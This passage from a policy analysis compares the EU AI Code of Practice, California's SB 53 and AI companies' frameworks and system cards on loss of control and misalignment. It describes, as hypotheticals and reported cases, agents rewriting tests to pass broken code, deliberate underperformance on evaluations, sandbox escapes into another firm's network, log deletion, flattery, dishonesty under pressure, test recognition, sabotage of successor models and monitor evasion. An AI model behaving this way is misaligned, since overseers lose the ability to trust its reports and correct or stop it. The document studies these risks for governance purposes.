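Falls in the value of shares don't count as property damage. If an escaped agent destroyed $300 million of a bank's property and the bank's shares lost $2 billion in value, the incident would still be below the threshold.

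California's wording requires the model to evade control, whereas the Code's definition covers any way in which people lose control. If a company came to depend on an obedient model and could no longer switch it off, only the Code's definition would apply. California's wording is broader in another respect, because it covers a model that evades its user even if the developer can still shut it down.

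The clause on unsupervised conduct could apply to a misaligned agent that had no control to escape because nobody was trying to control it, or to an obedient agent that a criminal had left to attack a hospital. The statute doesn't define "meaningful" oversight, so it is unclear whether an employee who approves hundreds of an agent's actions an hour would count. It also doesn't specify how to apply the crime of murder, which depends on a person's state of mind, to a model.

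SB 53 has the same gap between capability and propensity as the Code. A large developer's framework must describe how it uses thresholds to identify whether a model has "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". But the statute has no counterpart to the Code's rules on deception during tests or its duty to describe propensities. It also doesn't expressly require a threshold for each of the three kinds of conduct. The Attorney General could argue that a framework covering only weapons and hacking was incomplete, because evading control is part of the definition of catastrophic risk.

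The part of the framework on internal use comes closer to addressing misalignment. It must cover risks from a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms", and a developer would find that hard to do without asking whether the model tends to behave this way. The public can read only the developer's plan for handling these risks, because the summaries of its findings are confidential.

SB 53 also requires developers to report some failures of control as critical safety incidents. Loss of control qualifies if it causes death or bodily injury, and a single injury is enough. Deception can qualify without any injury, but only if three conditions hold:

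- The model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
- This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.
- The manner in which it happened demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

This is SB 53's most direct treatment of misaligned behaviour, but it requires developers to report an incident to the state rather than to address deception in a release verdict. Its whistleblower provisions are somewhat broader. They protect employees who assess or manage these risks, and they cover a frontier developer's other foundation models as well as its frontier models.

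### Four behaviours under the two texts

The differences are easier to see in specific cases. Suppose a large developer discovers one of the following behaviours in a model before releasing it.

| Behaviour | What the Code obliges the developer to tell the AI Office | What SB 53 obliges the developer to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating on coding tasks | A description of the tendency, and why loss of control is acceptable in light of it | Nothing specific, unless its catastrophic-risk assessment covered the cheating |
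| Deliberately underperforming in a test | How testers limited the deception, and why the risk is acceptable despite possible hidden abilities | A summary of the results that doesn't mislead readers about their reliability |
| Leaving the test environment and entering another firm's systems | Why loss of control is acceptable despite the escape | A summary of any assessment of whether such an escape could cause a catastrophe |
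| Persistently flattering users | A description of the tendency, but a verdict on flattery itself only if it is a systemic risk | Nothing specific |

**Cheating on coding tasks.** A user asks an agent to repair a program, and the agent rewrites the tests so that the broken program passes. This is misalignment with human intent, but the user can still stop the agent. The Code therefore requires the developer to consider what the cheating implies about loss of control, not to judge the cheating itself. The implications might be serious if the company also uses the agent to check the safety of other models. Under SB 53, a developer could reasonably decide that the cheating has no foreseeable connection with mass casualties and leave it out.

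The Code deals most directly with deliberate underperformance, because this behaviour undermines the test scores on which the tiers depend. A developer that caught its model underperforming would need to bring out the hidden ability or allow a larger safety margin. If it couldn't do either convincingly, it would have no sound basis for claiming that the model was too weak to escape control.

A model's deliberate underperformance on a test might also be a reportable incident under SB 53. The exception for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit deception, and an ordinary test of hacking ability isn't designed for that. But the developer could argue that a capability test isn't part of its "controls or monitoring", or that the behaviour didn't materially increase catastrophic risk. Either way, the developer would be taking a legal risk by publishing the low score without mentioning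 that the model had deliberately underperformed.

**Leaving the test environment.** An agent in a cybersecurity test breaks out of its sandbox and enters another company's network. Its developer failed to direct it reliably, so the escape is strong evidence of a risk of loss of control. The specified risk of cyber offence may also be relevant, although the Code describes it mainly as helping malicious people carry out attacks. If the break-in was a serious cybersecurity breach, the developer would have to send the AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that its model was involved.

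The agent has evaded its developer's control, so it seems to fit California's definition as well. But suppose it escaped through a software flaw and caused $20 million of damage, without deceiving or injuring anyone. On a literal reading, the developer might not have to report the incident to California, because the damage is far below $1 billion and the clauses on bodily injury and deception don't apply. The developer would still have to consider whether a similar escape could foreseeably cause a catastrophe, and summarise any such assessment when it released the model.

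A model that persistently praises whatever its users write may leave them with false beliefs about their work. This could meet the Code's definition of deception, which covers behaviour that "systematically produce[s] false beliefs in others". Flattery is therefore a possible source of loss of control, especially if the model also tells its overseers what they want to hear. It fits less well under harmful manipulation, which concerns the "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs, because flattery that a model learned from users rewarding it isn't obviously strategic.

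A signatory must also consider harm to public mental health when it compiles its wider list of possible risks, but it has to judge whether that harm is acceptable only if the harm is systemic, and therefore specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) discuss three ways to interpret "specific" in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*. If the whole category of risk has to be new, flattery is excluded because older models flatter people too. If the risk only has to come from abilities that advanced models possess, such as writing text, flattery could qualify. Hacker et al. would prefer a broad reading, but conclude that under the Act a risk is specific only if the most advanced models increase it significantly. A developer could therefore set flattery aside if its model's flattery was no more harmful than that of older models.

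SB 53 is even less likely to apply, because flattery doesn't involve any of the three kinds of conduct, and harm to thousands of users in separate conversations would probably not count as a single incident.

### The dispute over the Code's list of risks

Loss of control is on the Code's compulsory list, while discrimination and invasion of privacy are not. This was among the most disputed choices in the drafting. Early drafts also put infringements of fundamental rights on the list, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's General Purpose AI Code*. The third draft, of March 2025, moved them to a category of risks that developers had to address only if they found them. The drafters explained that businesses use general-purpose models in many ways the original developers can't know about, so those businesses should be responsible.

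CDT (2024), a digital-rights organisation, had already criticised the first draft for giving too much weight to theoretical risks because of their potentially catastrophic scale. It wanted the drafters to weigh probability against severity explicitly. It also wanted a broader description of discrimination, citing evidence of serious bias in existing models.

The third draft went in the opposite direction. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* objected that it moved discrimination from the compulsory list to the optional one. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) pointed out that Recital 110 of the AI Act expressly mentions bias, discrimination and harm to privacy. The joint letter *Civil society's urgent warning* (CDT, 2025) protested that the draft also made it voluntary to address child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared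 without consent. Legislators who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission's executive vice-president, calling the change "dangerous, undemocratic" (*Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, 2025). They said they had always intended the most influential providers to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy.

The final Code kept the four compulsory risks and strengthened the requirement to consider others. Signatories must now draw on examples such as discrimination, privacy and abusive images when they compile their list of possible risks, but they may conclude that none of these risks is systemic. The description of harmful manipulation also mentions damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights.

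Reactions to the final text were mixed. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, said that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* called the text a significant step towards protecting rights, but stressed that the Code was voluntary. Hacker and colleagues still see a "fundamental rights gap", because developers and the AI Office may not give discrimination much attention when it isn't on the compulsory list.

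The drafters' strongest argument comes from the Act's definition of systemic risk, which covers risks specific to the most advanced models. Older models can discriminate against people but have little ability to escape control, so loss of control fits the definition more clearly. Hacker and colleagues consider the definition a mistake because less advanced models can also cause widespread harm. The drafters' argument about responsibility is weaker, because a company that chooses to screen job applicants with a model may not be able to remove a bias the model acquired in training. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that such biases may escape scrutiny when intervention would be most effective.

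Other critics think the law doesn't address control enough. Tech Policy Press' *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* argues that the Act borrows the idea of systemic risk from AI safety research without engaging with alignment, control or corrigibility (a model's willingness to let people correct it). The criticism applies less to the Code, which lists misalignment and a model's resistance to having its goals changed as causes of loss of control. But the Code still lets a developer define its tiers without referring to either.

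The drafters didn't have to choose between discrimination and loss of control, because developers could assess both. Adding discrimination to the compulsory list would create a problem, however, because Measure 4.1 requires a tier based on capabilities for every specified risk, and the Code classifies discriminatory bias as a propensity. Developers would have to define a capability that stood in for bias, or the AI Office would have to accept tiers based on how models tend to behave. Such tiers would also be useful for misalignment.

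## The acceptance criteria developers have written for loss of control

The Code and SB 53 both let developers decide how much risk of losing control is too much, so the standards are in the companies' own frameworks. OpenAI describes how capable and how stealthy a model would have to be to reach each level of risk. Microsoft has named the risk but set no limit. xAI set a numerical limit on dishonesty and later removed it, while Anthropic relies on a written argument.

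### METR's model framework

METR's template for developers following the Code shows what a measurable criterion might look like. It proposes two tiers for loss of control. A model reaches the first, for AI research and development, if it can complete at least half of a set of realistic machine-learning projects that take human experts eight hours or more, or if it more than doubles the speed at which machine-learning researchers work. METR is concerned that such a model could help build better models faster than people can supervise them.

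The second tier covers sabotage inside the AI company. A model reaches this tier if it could weaken security enough to copy itself out, undermine safety research, secretly misalign its successors, subvert monitoring, or set up lasting rogue copies of itself with access to substantial computing power. Before using such a model internally, the developer would have to monitor its written reasoning, limit its permissions, require human oversight of high-stakes decisions, and search code and training data for signs of sabotage. The developer would also have to announce that the model had reached the tier, even if it never released the model.

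Only the first tier has numbers. METR acknowledges that its descriptions don't always explain how to measure a tier, and that the safeguards may be insufficient. The November revision adds that METR does not believe the template reduces risks to acceptable levels. A company that copied the template word for word therefore couldn't cite METR's approval as a reason to accept the risk.

### OpenAI's three tiers

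OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, in a version from before summer 2026, is both the company's framework under California's SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the Code. In defining loss of control, OpenAI took people's inability to direct, modify or shut down a model from the Code, and took evasion of control and autonomous crimes such as murder and theft from SB 53.

It then defined three tiers by what a model can do:

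- **Tier 1:** The model reliably completes complex tasks but isn't as good as an expert. It has a basic awareness of its situation when testers draw it out, and it deceives people only in narrow scenarios with heavy prompting.
- **Tier 2:** The model is about as useful as an expert on long, complex tasks. It can reliably evade several kinds of evaluation, including monitors that read its written reasoning.
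- **Tier 3:** The model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and can work alone for long periods. It is stealthy enough that monitoring can't reliably detect attempts to evade human control or rule them out.

Each of the upper tiers describes a model that is both skilled at its work and able to hide what it does. OpenAI doesn't explain how it would classify a model with only one of these abilities, such as one that is mediocre at programming but very good at concealing its actions. Tier 3 is also hard to test for, because if monitoring can't rule out evasion, a tier 3 model could produce the same clean record as a harmless one.

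OpenAI partly deals with this problem through caution. It has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule out that the model had done so. It also treats the capability found in any one test as a minimum, since better tools and prompting may reveal more.

OpenAI sets in advance the performance levels that suggest a model may have reached a new tier, but it doesn't publish them in the framework. The final decision is a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. OpenAI calls its tiers for loss of control exploratory, except where the risk comes from AI improving itself, and warns that they may change substantially.

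OpenAI's general rule is that it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds safeguards that reduce the risk sufficiently. But it doesn't specify which of these tiers are acceptable with which safeguards, so the rule could support either releasing a tier 2 model or holding it back. OpenAI does promise to record why it considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning, as the Code requires.

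### Microsoft's missing criterion

In February 2026, Microsoft added loss of control to the capabilities it tracks. The change log in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) attributes that year's update to the completion of the Code, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

Microsoft rates a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, and releases the model only if safeguards keep the rating at low or medium. It hasn't defined these levels for loss of control, so it can't yet apply its release rule to that risk. The company says it is still researching how to test for loss of control before deployment and how to set "appropriate risk acceptance criteria".

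Microsoft's autonomy levels could partly fill the gap. A model is at the high level if it can do several days' worth of general human work on its own, or the vast majority of coding tasks as well as an expert. It is at the critical level if it can automate all AI research and development at a fraction of the cost of human labour. Testers can measure these abilities more easily than stealth. However, the abilities don't show whether a model would resist being stopped, since a model that can work alone for days could still stop whenever told to, and a less capable one might resist.

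Microsoft signed the Code, and Measure 4.1 requires at least one measurable tier for loss of control. Microsoft's published framework doesn't appear to include one. Microsoft could argue that its autonomy levels count as measurable tiers, or it may have given the AI Office a more detailed framework.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and Mistral

Google DeepMind announced the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) said in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that the company was expanding the kinds of risk it covers and refining how it assesses them. Google updated the announcement in April 2026.

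METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' published policies, including Meta's Frontier AI Framework and that version of Google DeepMind's policy. Mistral isn't one of the twelve. As a signatory of the Code, it needs a safety framework for any model with systemic risk, though it might not have to publish all of it. Searches found no framework from Mistral.

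The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) ranked Mistral last and gave failing grades to Mistral, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth. The grades cover much more than acceptance criteria, so a high rank doesn't mean a company has a strict limit on loss of control.

### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI had the simplest rule. In August 2025, it published xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), under which it would accept the risk of loss of control if a model's dishonesty rate was below 1 in 2 on a benchmark called MASK. The company kept the rule in xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which it updated on 30 December, two days before SB 53 took effect. It stated that this version complied with the California law.

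The MASK benchmark (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) measures honesty separately from accuracy. Testers first ask a model a neutral question to find out what it believes, then pressure it to lie. An answer that contradicts that belief counts as dishonest, but a false answer that the model believes does not.

xAI considered specific scenarios for loss of control too speculative to describe precisely. It therefore measured tendencies that might make such scenarios more likely, especially deception and sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement). It tracked abilities such as hacking separately, as part of its work on misuse. There is some sense in this approach, because people who supervise a model depend partly on what it tells them. A model that often lies under pressure is harder to supervise.

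Another advantage of the rule is that outsiders can check it. MASK is a public benchmark, so anyone who measured a rate of 60% could say the model had failed without interpreting words such as "nuanced" or "meaningful". xAI could have made the rule stricter by changing one number.

Half is a very permissive limit, however. For restricted questions about biology and chemistry, xAI accepted a model only if it answered fewer than 1 in 20. The two tests measure different things, but xAI didn't explain why it set the dishonesty limit so much higher.

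The rule also had no safety margin. A model that lies in 480 of 1,000 test answers has a measured rate of 48%, which passes. But the sampling error is about three percentage points either way, so the true rate could be 51%. To be confident of staying below 50%, a developer would have to set its limit on the measured score at about 47%, even before allowing for weaknesses in the test.

A larger problem is that the rule counts lies regardless of what they are about. Suppose one model lies in 490 of 1,000 answers, always about trivial matters. Another lies in only 20, but always to hide that it tampered with its operators' logs. Both pass, and the second scores much better even though it is far more dangerous. An agent could also delete the logs without saying anything, which wouldn't affect its score.

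xAI acknowledged another weakness, which is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. The company also used a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's question, to tell its models not to deceive people. If testers include that instruction, a model could score well without being equally honest when a customer gives it different instructions.

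AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". That is a little too harsh, because a model that lies readily gives its overseers a reason to distrust its reports. But the criticism is right about a low score, because a model's honesty in answering questions is weak evidence about what it would do with access to a company's servers.

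The limit soon failed to stop a release. According to a later version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI announced a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, the week after it published the framework. The model's dishonesty rate was 71.9%. xAI argued that the overall risk was still low because the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and few people would use it as a general assistant. The rule was clear, but xAI based its decision on reasons that weren't in the rule.

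The argument about capabilities was reasonable, since a weak model can do less damage. The argument about use was less convincing, because coding agents can change files and run programs, which gives them more opportunities to escape control than a chatbot has. SB 53 wasn't in force yet, but if xAI had released the model the same way in January 2026, it would have risked a penalty for breaking its own framework.

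xAI's latest version, the *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on 30 June and no longer includes the limit. The company now promises to release a model only if it has determined that each systemic risk and the overall risk are acceptable, with a safety margin. It refers to risk tiers but doesn't publish them, and it gives no numerical limit. The company says it addresses loss of control by supervising models, training them not to deceive or flatter, and testing agents in sandboxes.

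Two sentences in xAI's explanation of how it judges remaining risk also appear word for word in OpenAI's framework. Both companies commit to considering the scale and probability of harm, the adequacy of their safeguards, their risk tiers and a safety margin. Neither has published the point at which these considerations should lead it to refuse a release, so the two could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

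### Anthropic's written argument

Anthropic keeps two frameworks. Before SB 53 took effect, the company announced that it would use a new Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with that law and other regulations. Anthropic said the new framework covered sabotage and loss of control and sorted models into tiers, but the announcement doesn't list the tiers. The company's older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and could go beyond the law or differ from it.

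Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets a misalignment threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate ability to pursue goals and act deceptively. A system crosses the threshold if it could plausibly commit sabotage that would irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe.

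For now, Anthropic is mainly concerned with models that AI companies use internally, which might tamper with the training of their successors or with evidence about their own safety. The same model could therefore cross Anthropic's threshold at a company that lets it help train other models, but not at one that uses it only to answer customers' emails. OpenAI's tiers depend only on a model's abilities, so the model would be in the same tier at both companies.

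Once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic promises to describe its capabilities and propensities, the company's monitoring and the overall risk in a Risk Report. Under the stricter standard, which is in a separate column of recommendations for the whole industry, a developer should make "a strong argument" that its systems won't carry out sabotage of this kind. Anthropic expects to keep meeting this standard but doesn't guarantee it, because future models may be better at detecting and manipulating tests.

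The argument should change as models improve. At first, the developer may be able to rely mainly on a model's limited abilities. Later, the developer would probably need evidence that it has restricted the model's access and reviews its code, that the model can't commit sabotage without being noticed, that staff monitor how the company uses it, and that the model has no tendency to deceive or manipulate people. The eight claims in Anthropic's August report follow this general pattern.

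Anthropic recommends a higher standard of evidence once AI can automate AI research. A model would meet that threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if it doubled the pace of progress, a possibility Anthropic considered for Mythos 5.2. In the company's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two years of progress in one would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

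By then, models may be doing much of the research behind the company's risk assessment, so Anthropic recommends that a developer carefully consider whether the models have manipulated the evidence. A fixed limit on a benchmark score would not require this.

Three invented models show how the two approaches differ.

| Model's behaviour | xAI's 2025 rule | A written argument |
|---|---|---|
| Lies in 55% of answers under pressure, but has no access to important systems | Fails | Could pass, because the model has little chance to do harm |
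| Lies in 2% of answers under pressure, but deletes logs in one internal task in 1,000 | Passes | Should fail if someone notices the deletions and takes them seriously |
| Recognises tests and behaves well in them, but would sabotage its successor | Passes | Could pass, unless monitoring or other evidence exposes the model |

The written argument works better for the second model because it can include any evidence, even an incident that no benchmark was designed to find. But the result depends on who writes the argument, and a team under pressure to release might describe the deletions as a harmless software fault. xAI's rule would at least have produced the same result for a given score, whoever read it.

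Neither approach reliably catches the third model. Anthropic's is more likely to, because it covers monitoring and access as well as behaviour in tests. But a longer argument wouldn't help if the company had no independent source of evidence.

It's also harder to say when an argument has failed. Anthropic concedes that companies may have very different views of what counts as good risk assessment, and it would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. Williams and Freund found in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the rewritten policy required independent review of a Risk Report only if the model was "highly capable", a very demanding standard, and Anthropic had significantly redacted the report. Anthropic said that no well-established organisations existed to carry out broader reviews. Williams and Freund replied that the company could help create them by promising to work with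 them.

A failed argument wouldn't necessarily stop a release either. Anthropic explains in its Risk Reports whether it believes the benefits to the world justify the risks. It could therefore conclude that the risk across the industry was unacceptably high and still release its own model. If part of its reasoning were that competitors already posed similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, would have to approve the report.

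| Framework | Criterion for loss of control or misalignment | Numerical limit | Consequence of reaching it | Laws or codes it cites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, before summer 2026 | Three tiers of skill at work and ability to evade monitoring | None published | Release only if safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable | SB 53, AI Act and the Code |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | None yet, though it has levels for autonomy | None | No specific consequence | SB 53, AI Act, the Code and the RAISE Act |
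| xAI, December 2025 | Dishonesty on MASK | Below 50% | Risk not acceptable for deployment | SB 53 |
| xAI, June 2026 | Risk tiers that it doesn't publish | None published | Release only if the risk is acceptable | AI Act and the Code |
| Anthropic's voluntary policy, July 2026 | Plausible ability to commit catastrophic sabotage, given the model's use | None | Describe the risk in a Risk Report; a "strong argument" is recommended | SB 53, which it leaves to separate documents |

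### Studies of the frameworks

Stelling, Yang and colleagues compared company practices with the Code as soon as it appeared. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (July 2025), they matched quotations to the Code's safety and security measures and listed the measures for which they found fewer than three relevant quotations. This can show which measures companies rarely mention.

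Matching quotations from a company's framework to the Code's measures is less useful for judging how strict the company is, because a vague promise can be quoted as easily as a precise one. xAI's 2026 framework would probably match more of the measures than its 2025 framework did, because it follows the Code's steps from risk identification to acceptance. But only the 2025 version lets a reader check whether a particular model is within xAI's limit.

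*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) compares AI safety practices with established risk management in other fields. It reviews the literature on each stage of the process, from planning to reducing risk, and sorts the unsolved problems by whether they reflect a lack of scientific consensus, a conflict with established methods, or a failure to carry out methods that experts already agree on. It concludes that emerging practices for frontier AI are often out of line with established risk management and may even undermine it.

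In the standard process, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk while planning, then analyses the risks and compares the results with those criteria. xAI's dishonesty limit fits this sequence better than the other companies' criteria for loss of control. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and OpenAI bases the decision on a judgement of all the evidence.

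xAI's example shows that following the standard sequence isn't enough, because a company can set a clear limit in advance on something that has little connection with the danger. If nobody knows which measurement predicts loss of control, the problem belongs mainly in the first of the three groups, and better management inside the companies won't solve it.

The Future of Life Institute's grades also give some support to approaches that don't depend on one number. The institute's reviewers ranked Anthropic first overall, partly for its comparatively established framework, and OpenAI first for risk assessment because it runs a broader set of evaluations and works with a range of outside testers.

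### Whether legal force makes developers promise less

SB 53 gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, though they may not have acted on it. The best-known case of a company weakening a promise is Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) promised that the company would neither train nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe until it had safeguards to keep the risks acceptably low. Readers generally took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards weren't ready. On 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic (2026) announced a rewritten policy without that promise.

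Anthropic's main explanation was competition. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation hadn't yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. It therefore separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

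Williams and Freund report a second reason. Under the old policy, reaching a higher capability threshold could have required very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic therefore had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached one, which could have misled the public about the risk.

The old pledge was also weaker than many people thought. The first version of the policy, from 2023, let Anthropic relax its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or would soon pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. This clause was in a footnote. Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the pledge was binding.

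They disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning that Anthropic considered the danger serious, whereas a report in which it calls the risk too high but defends the release attracts less attention. Anthropic had also dropped a promise that, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, it would write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

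On reflection, Williams and Freund became more positive. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and either fallen behind or used the footnote to avoid complying. Using the footnote would have encouraged the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Williams and Freund thought it better to drop the pledge openly and publish more about the risks, including those from models that Anthropic uses only internally. They also noted that the company hadn't weakened any existing safeguards.

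Their argument is persuasive if Anthropic was never going to pause, but it doesn't show that the pledge was worthless. Even a conditional promise makes a company explain publicly why it is using the exception. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will cite Anthropic's decision to justify weakening their own commitments without publishing more in return.

None of this is evidence that Anthropic acted for legal reasons. Before SB 53 took effect, the company had put its legal commitments in a separate framework and called the Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, so the law's duty to comply with a published framework probably didn't cover the pledge. The law's ban on misleading statements could still have applied, but Anthropic would have had the same competitive reason to drop the pledge without SB 53.

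xAI's change looks more suspicious. Its limit on dishonesty was in the document it wrote for SB 53, so it became enforceable on 1 January 2026, and by the end of June it was gone. In the new framework, xAI doesn't give a specific reason for removing it. But there was a good reason to replace it, because critics had shown how little it measured. The Code also requires tiers based on capabilities, and dishonesty is a propensity. The new version adds a promise not to proceed with a model unless its systemic risks are acceptable. The promise is broader than the old limit, although much harder to check.

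Microsoft, by contrast, added loss of control to its framework after the new rules were complete, and its change log links the addition to those rules. In a document written with the rules in mind, it also promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it can't sufficiently reduce. So legally binding rules don't always lead companies to drop pledges to pause. To apply this pledge to loss of control, however, Microsoft would first have to decide how much risk reduction is sufficient.

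Keeping legal and voluntary commitments in separate documents may matter more than any single deletion. OpenAI has a voluntary Preparedness Framework alongside its legal framework, and says it uses the voluntary one to advance the science of managing severe risks and to describe practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic says it separates the two so that its policy can concentrate on the most important measures for the catastrophic risks it prioritises, without having to cover every legal obligation.

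These reasons are sensible, and a company that had to put all its ambitions into a binding document might state fewer of those ambitions. But any stricter limit in a voluntary document then falls outside the framework that California can enforce.

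## What release documents have said since the rules applied

A company uses its framework to explain how it will judge its models, and a system card to explain how it judged one of them. Readers can compare the cards by asking five questions. Does the conclusion address loss of control or misalignment? Does the developer call the risk acceptable, and by what criterion? Does it state a safety margin? Does it name conditions that would undo the conclusion? Does it cite the Code or SB 53?

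In spring 2025, a company could avoid all these questions by not publishing a card. OpenAI did so that April with GPT-4.1, which it said outperformed some of its existing models, particularly at programming. A spokesperson said that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and so wouldn't get a card, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). No law then in force defined "frontier", so OpenAI could use its own definition. Today, SB 53 would require a transparency report for GPT-4.1, whatever OpenAI called it, if its training had used more than 10^26 operations.

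By September 2026, OpenAI was publishing much more. Within four weeks of releasing GPT-6 Astra, it added appendices to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and on dots, a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. SB 53 probably didn't require the appendix on dots, because they are a product built on a model that already had a card.

### Four verdicts compared

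The earliest verdict in the table, for Claude Opus 4.5, dates from November 2025. The EU's rules already applied then, but the Commission couldn't yet enforce them and SB 53 hadn't taken effect. The other three verdicts date from September 2026, when authorities could enforce both. The answers cover only each developer's verdict and the introductory material around it, so a card may contain further detail elsewhere.

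| Question | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, 1 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, 22 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment or loss of control? | Misalignment: "broadly well-aligned model" | Misalignment: "low rather than very low" | Misalignment: "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" | Misalignment: risk is "low" |
| Acceptable, and by what criterion? | Not in those words; released under the "AI Safety Level 3 Standard" | Not in those words; a rating with no stated limit | Not in those words; a comparison with an earlier model | Not in those words; a rating that rests on the August Risk Report |
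| Safety margin? | None | "Wider safety margin", for cyber safeguards only | None | "Temporarily wider safety margin against jailbreaks" |
| Conditions that would undo it? | None | None, but Anthropic explains which supporting claims have weakened | None, but OpenAI warns that the model could evade monitoring | None |
| Cites either law? | No, only company policy | Yes, both | No | Not by name, but it cites Anthropic's compliance framework |

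All four verdicts address misalignment, and none mentions loss of control by name, although people can lose control of a well-aligned model too. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the Code, so they must decide whether the risk of loss of control is acceptable and give the AI Office their reasons. The public verdict alone doesn't show what they decided.

None of the developers calls the risk "acceptable" either. "Low" and "better aligned" describe the risk or the model, and readers have to infer from the release itself that the company was satisfied. Older verdicts were more closely tied to a decision. In November 2025, Anthropic wrote that it had deployed Opus 4.5 under a named safeguard standard, "informed by the testing described here". The cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which followed in February 2026, each had a section called "Release decision process". The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos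 5.1 has no section with that title, and the nearest equivalent describes how Anthropic assesses risk.

The two safety margins concern outsiders who try to get around Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic says its classifiers, the programs that screen requests, will block some harmless requests to make sure they catch harmful ones. It gives no figure for this margin and doesn't state a margin for misalignment.

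The missing conditions are the largest gap. Anthropic lists four limitations in the August Risk Report: its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, their capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale, they might recognise tests more often than it thinks, and some forms of misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. These are honest reasons for doubt, but a heading such as "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe" doesn't commit the company to anything unless the company also specifies how prevalent would be too much. By contrast, the developer of Heron, the invented coding agent, could check every month whether its monitor still caught 95% of evasion attempts.

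### Signs of the two laws in Anthropic's cards

In 2025, Anthropic described some of its tests of Opus 4.5 as "mandated by our Responsible Scaling Policy", which is the company's own voluntary document. Ten months later, it assessed Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 under both that policy and its Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic explains in the card that it uses the framework to comply with SB 53 and the Code.

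Some smaller details of the card also match the legal requirements. Anthropic says that the quality of Claude's output varies by language, the model produces only text, and people can contact the company through its support page. SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish this kind of information. Anthropic also says that outside evaluators contribute to its judgements on "systemic risk areas" and its decisions about launching models. "Systemic risk" is the EU's term, and the Code requires developers to tell the AI Office whether evaluators contributed to the decision.

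The clearest sign may be the tier for harmful manipulation, a risk the Code requires developers to assess and SB 53 doesn't mention. Anthropic tested how well a version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual refusals could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. The model scored in the range Anthropic associates with its second tier. The company called the result inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and appeared to have become too easy. Both criticisms are fair, but the Code still requires the company to allow for the uncertainty.

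The outside testing was also limited. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for 10 business days, half the period the Code suggests for most evaluations. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It concluded that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR said it hadn't tried to verify whether Anthropic was complying with any particular threshold. METR assessed the model's ability to do AI research, so its findings give little independent support to the "low" rating for misalignment.

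### Why the rating changed from "very low" to "low"

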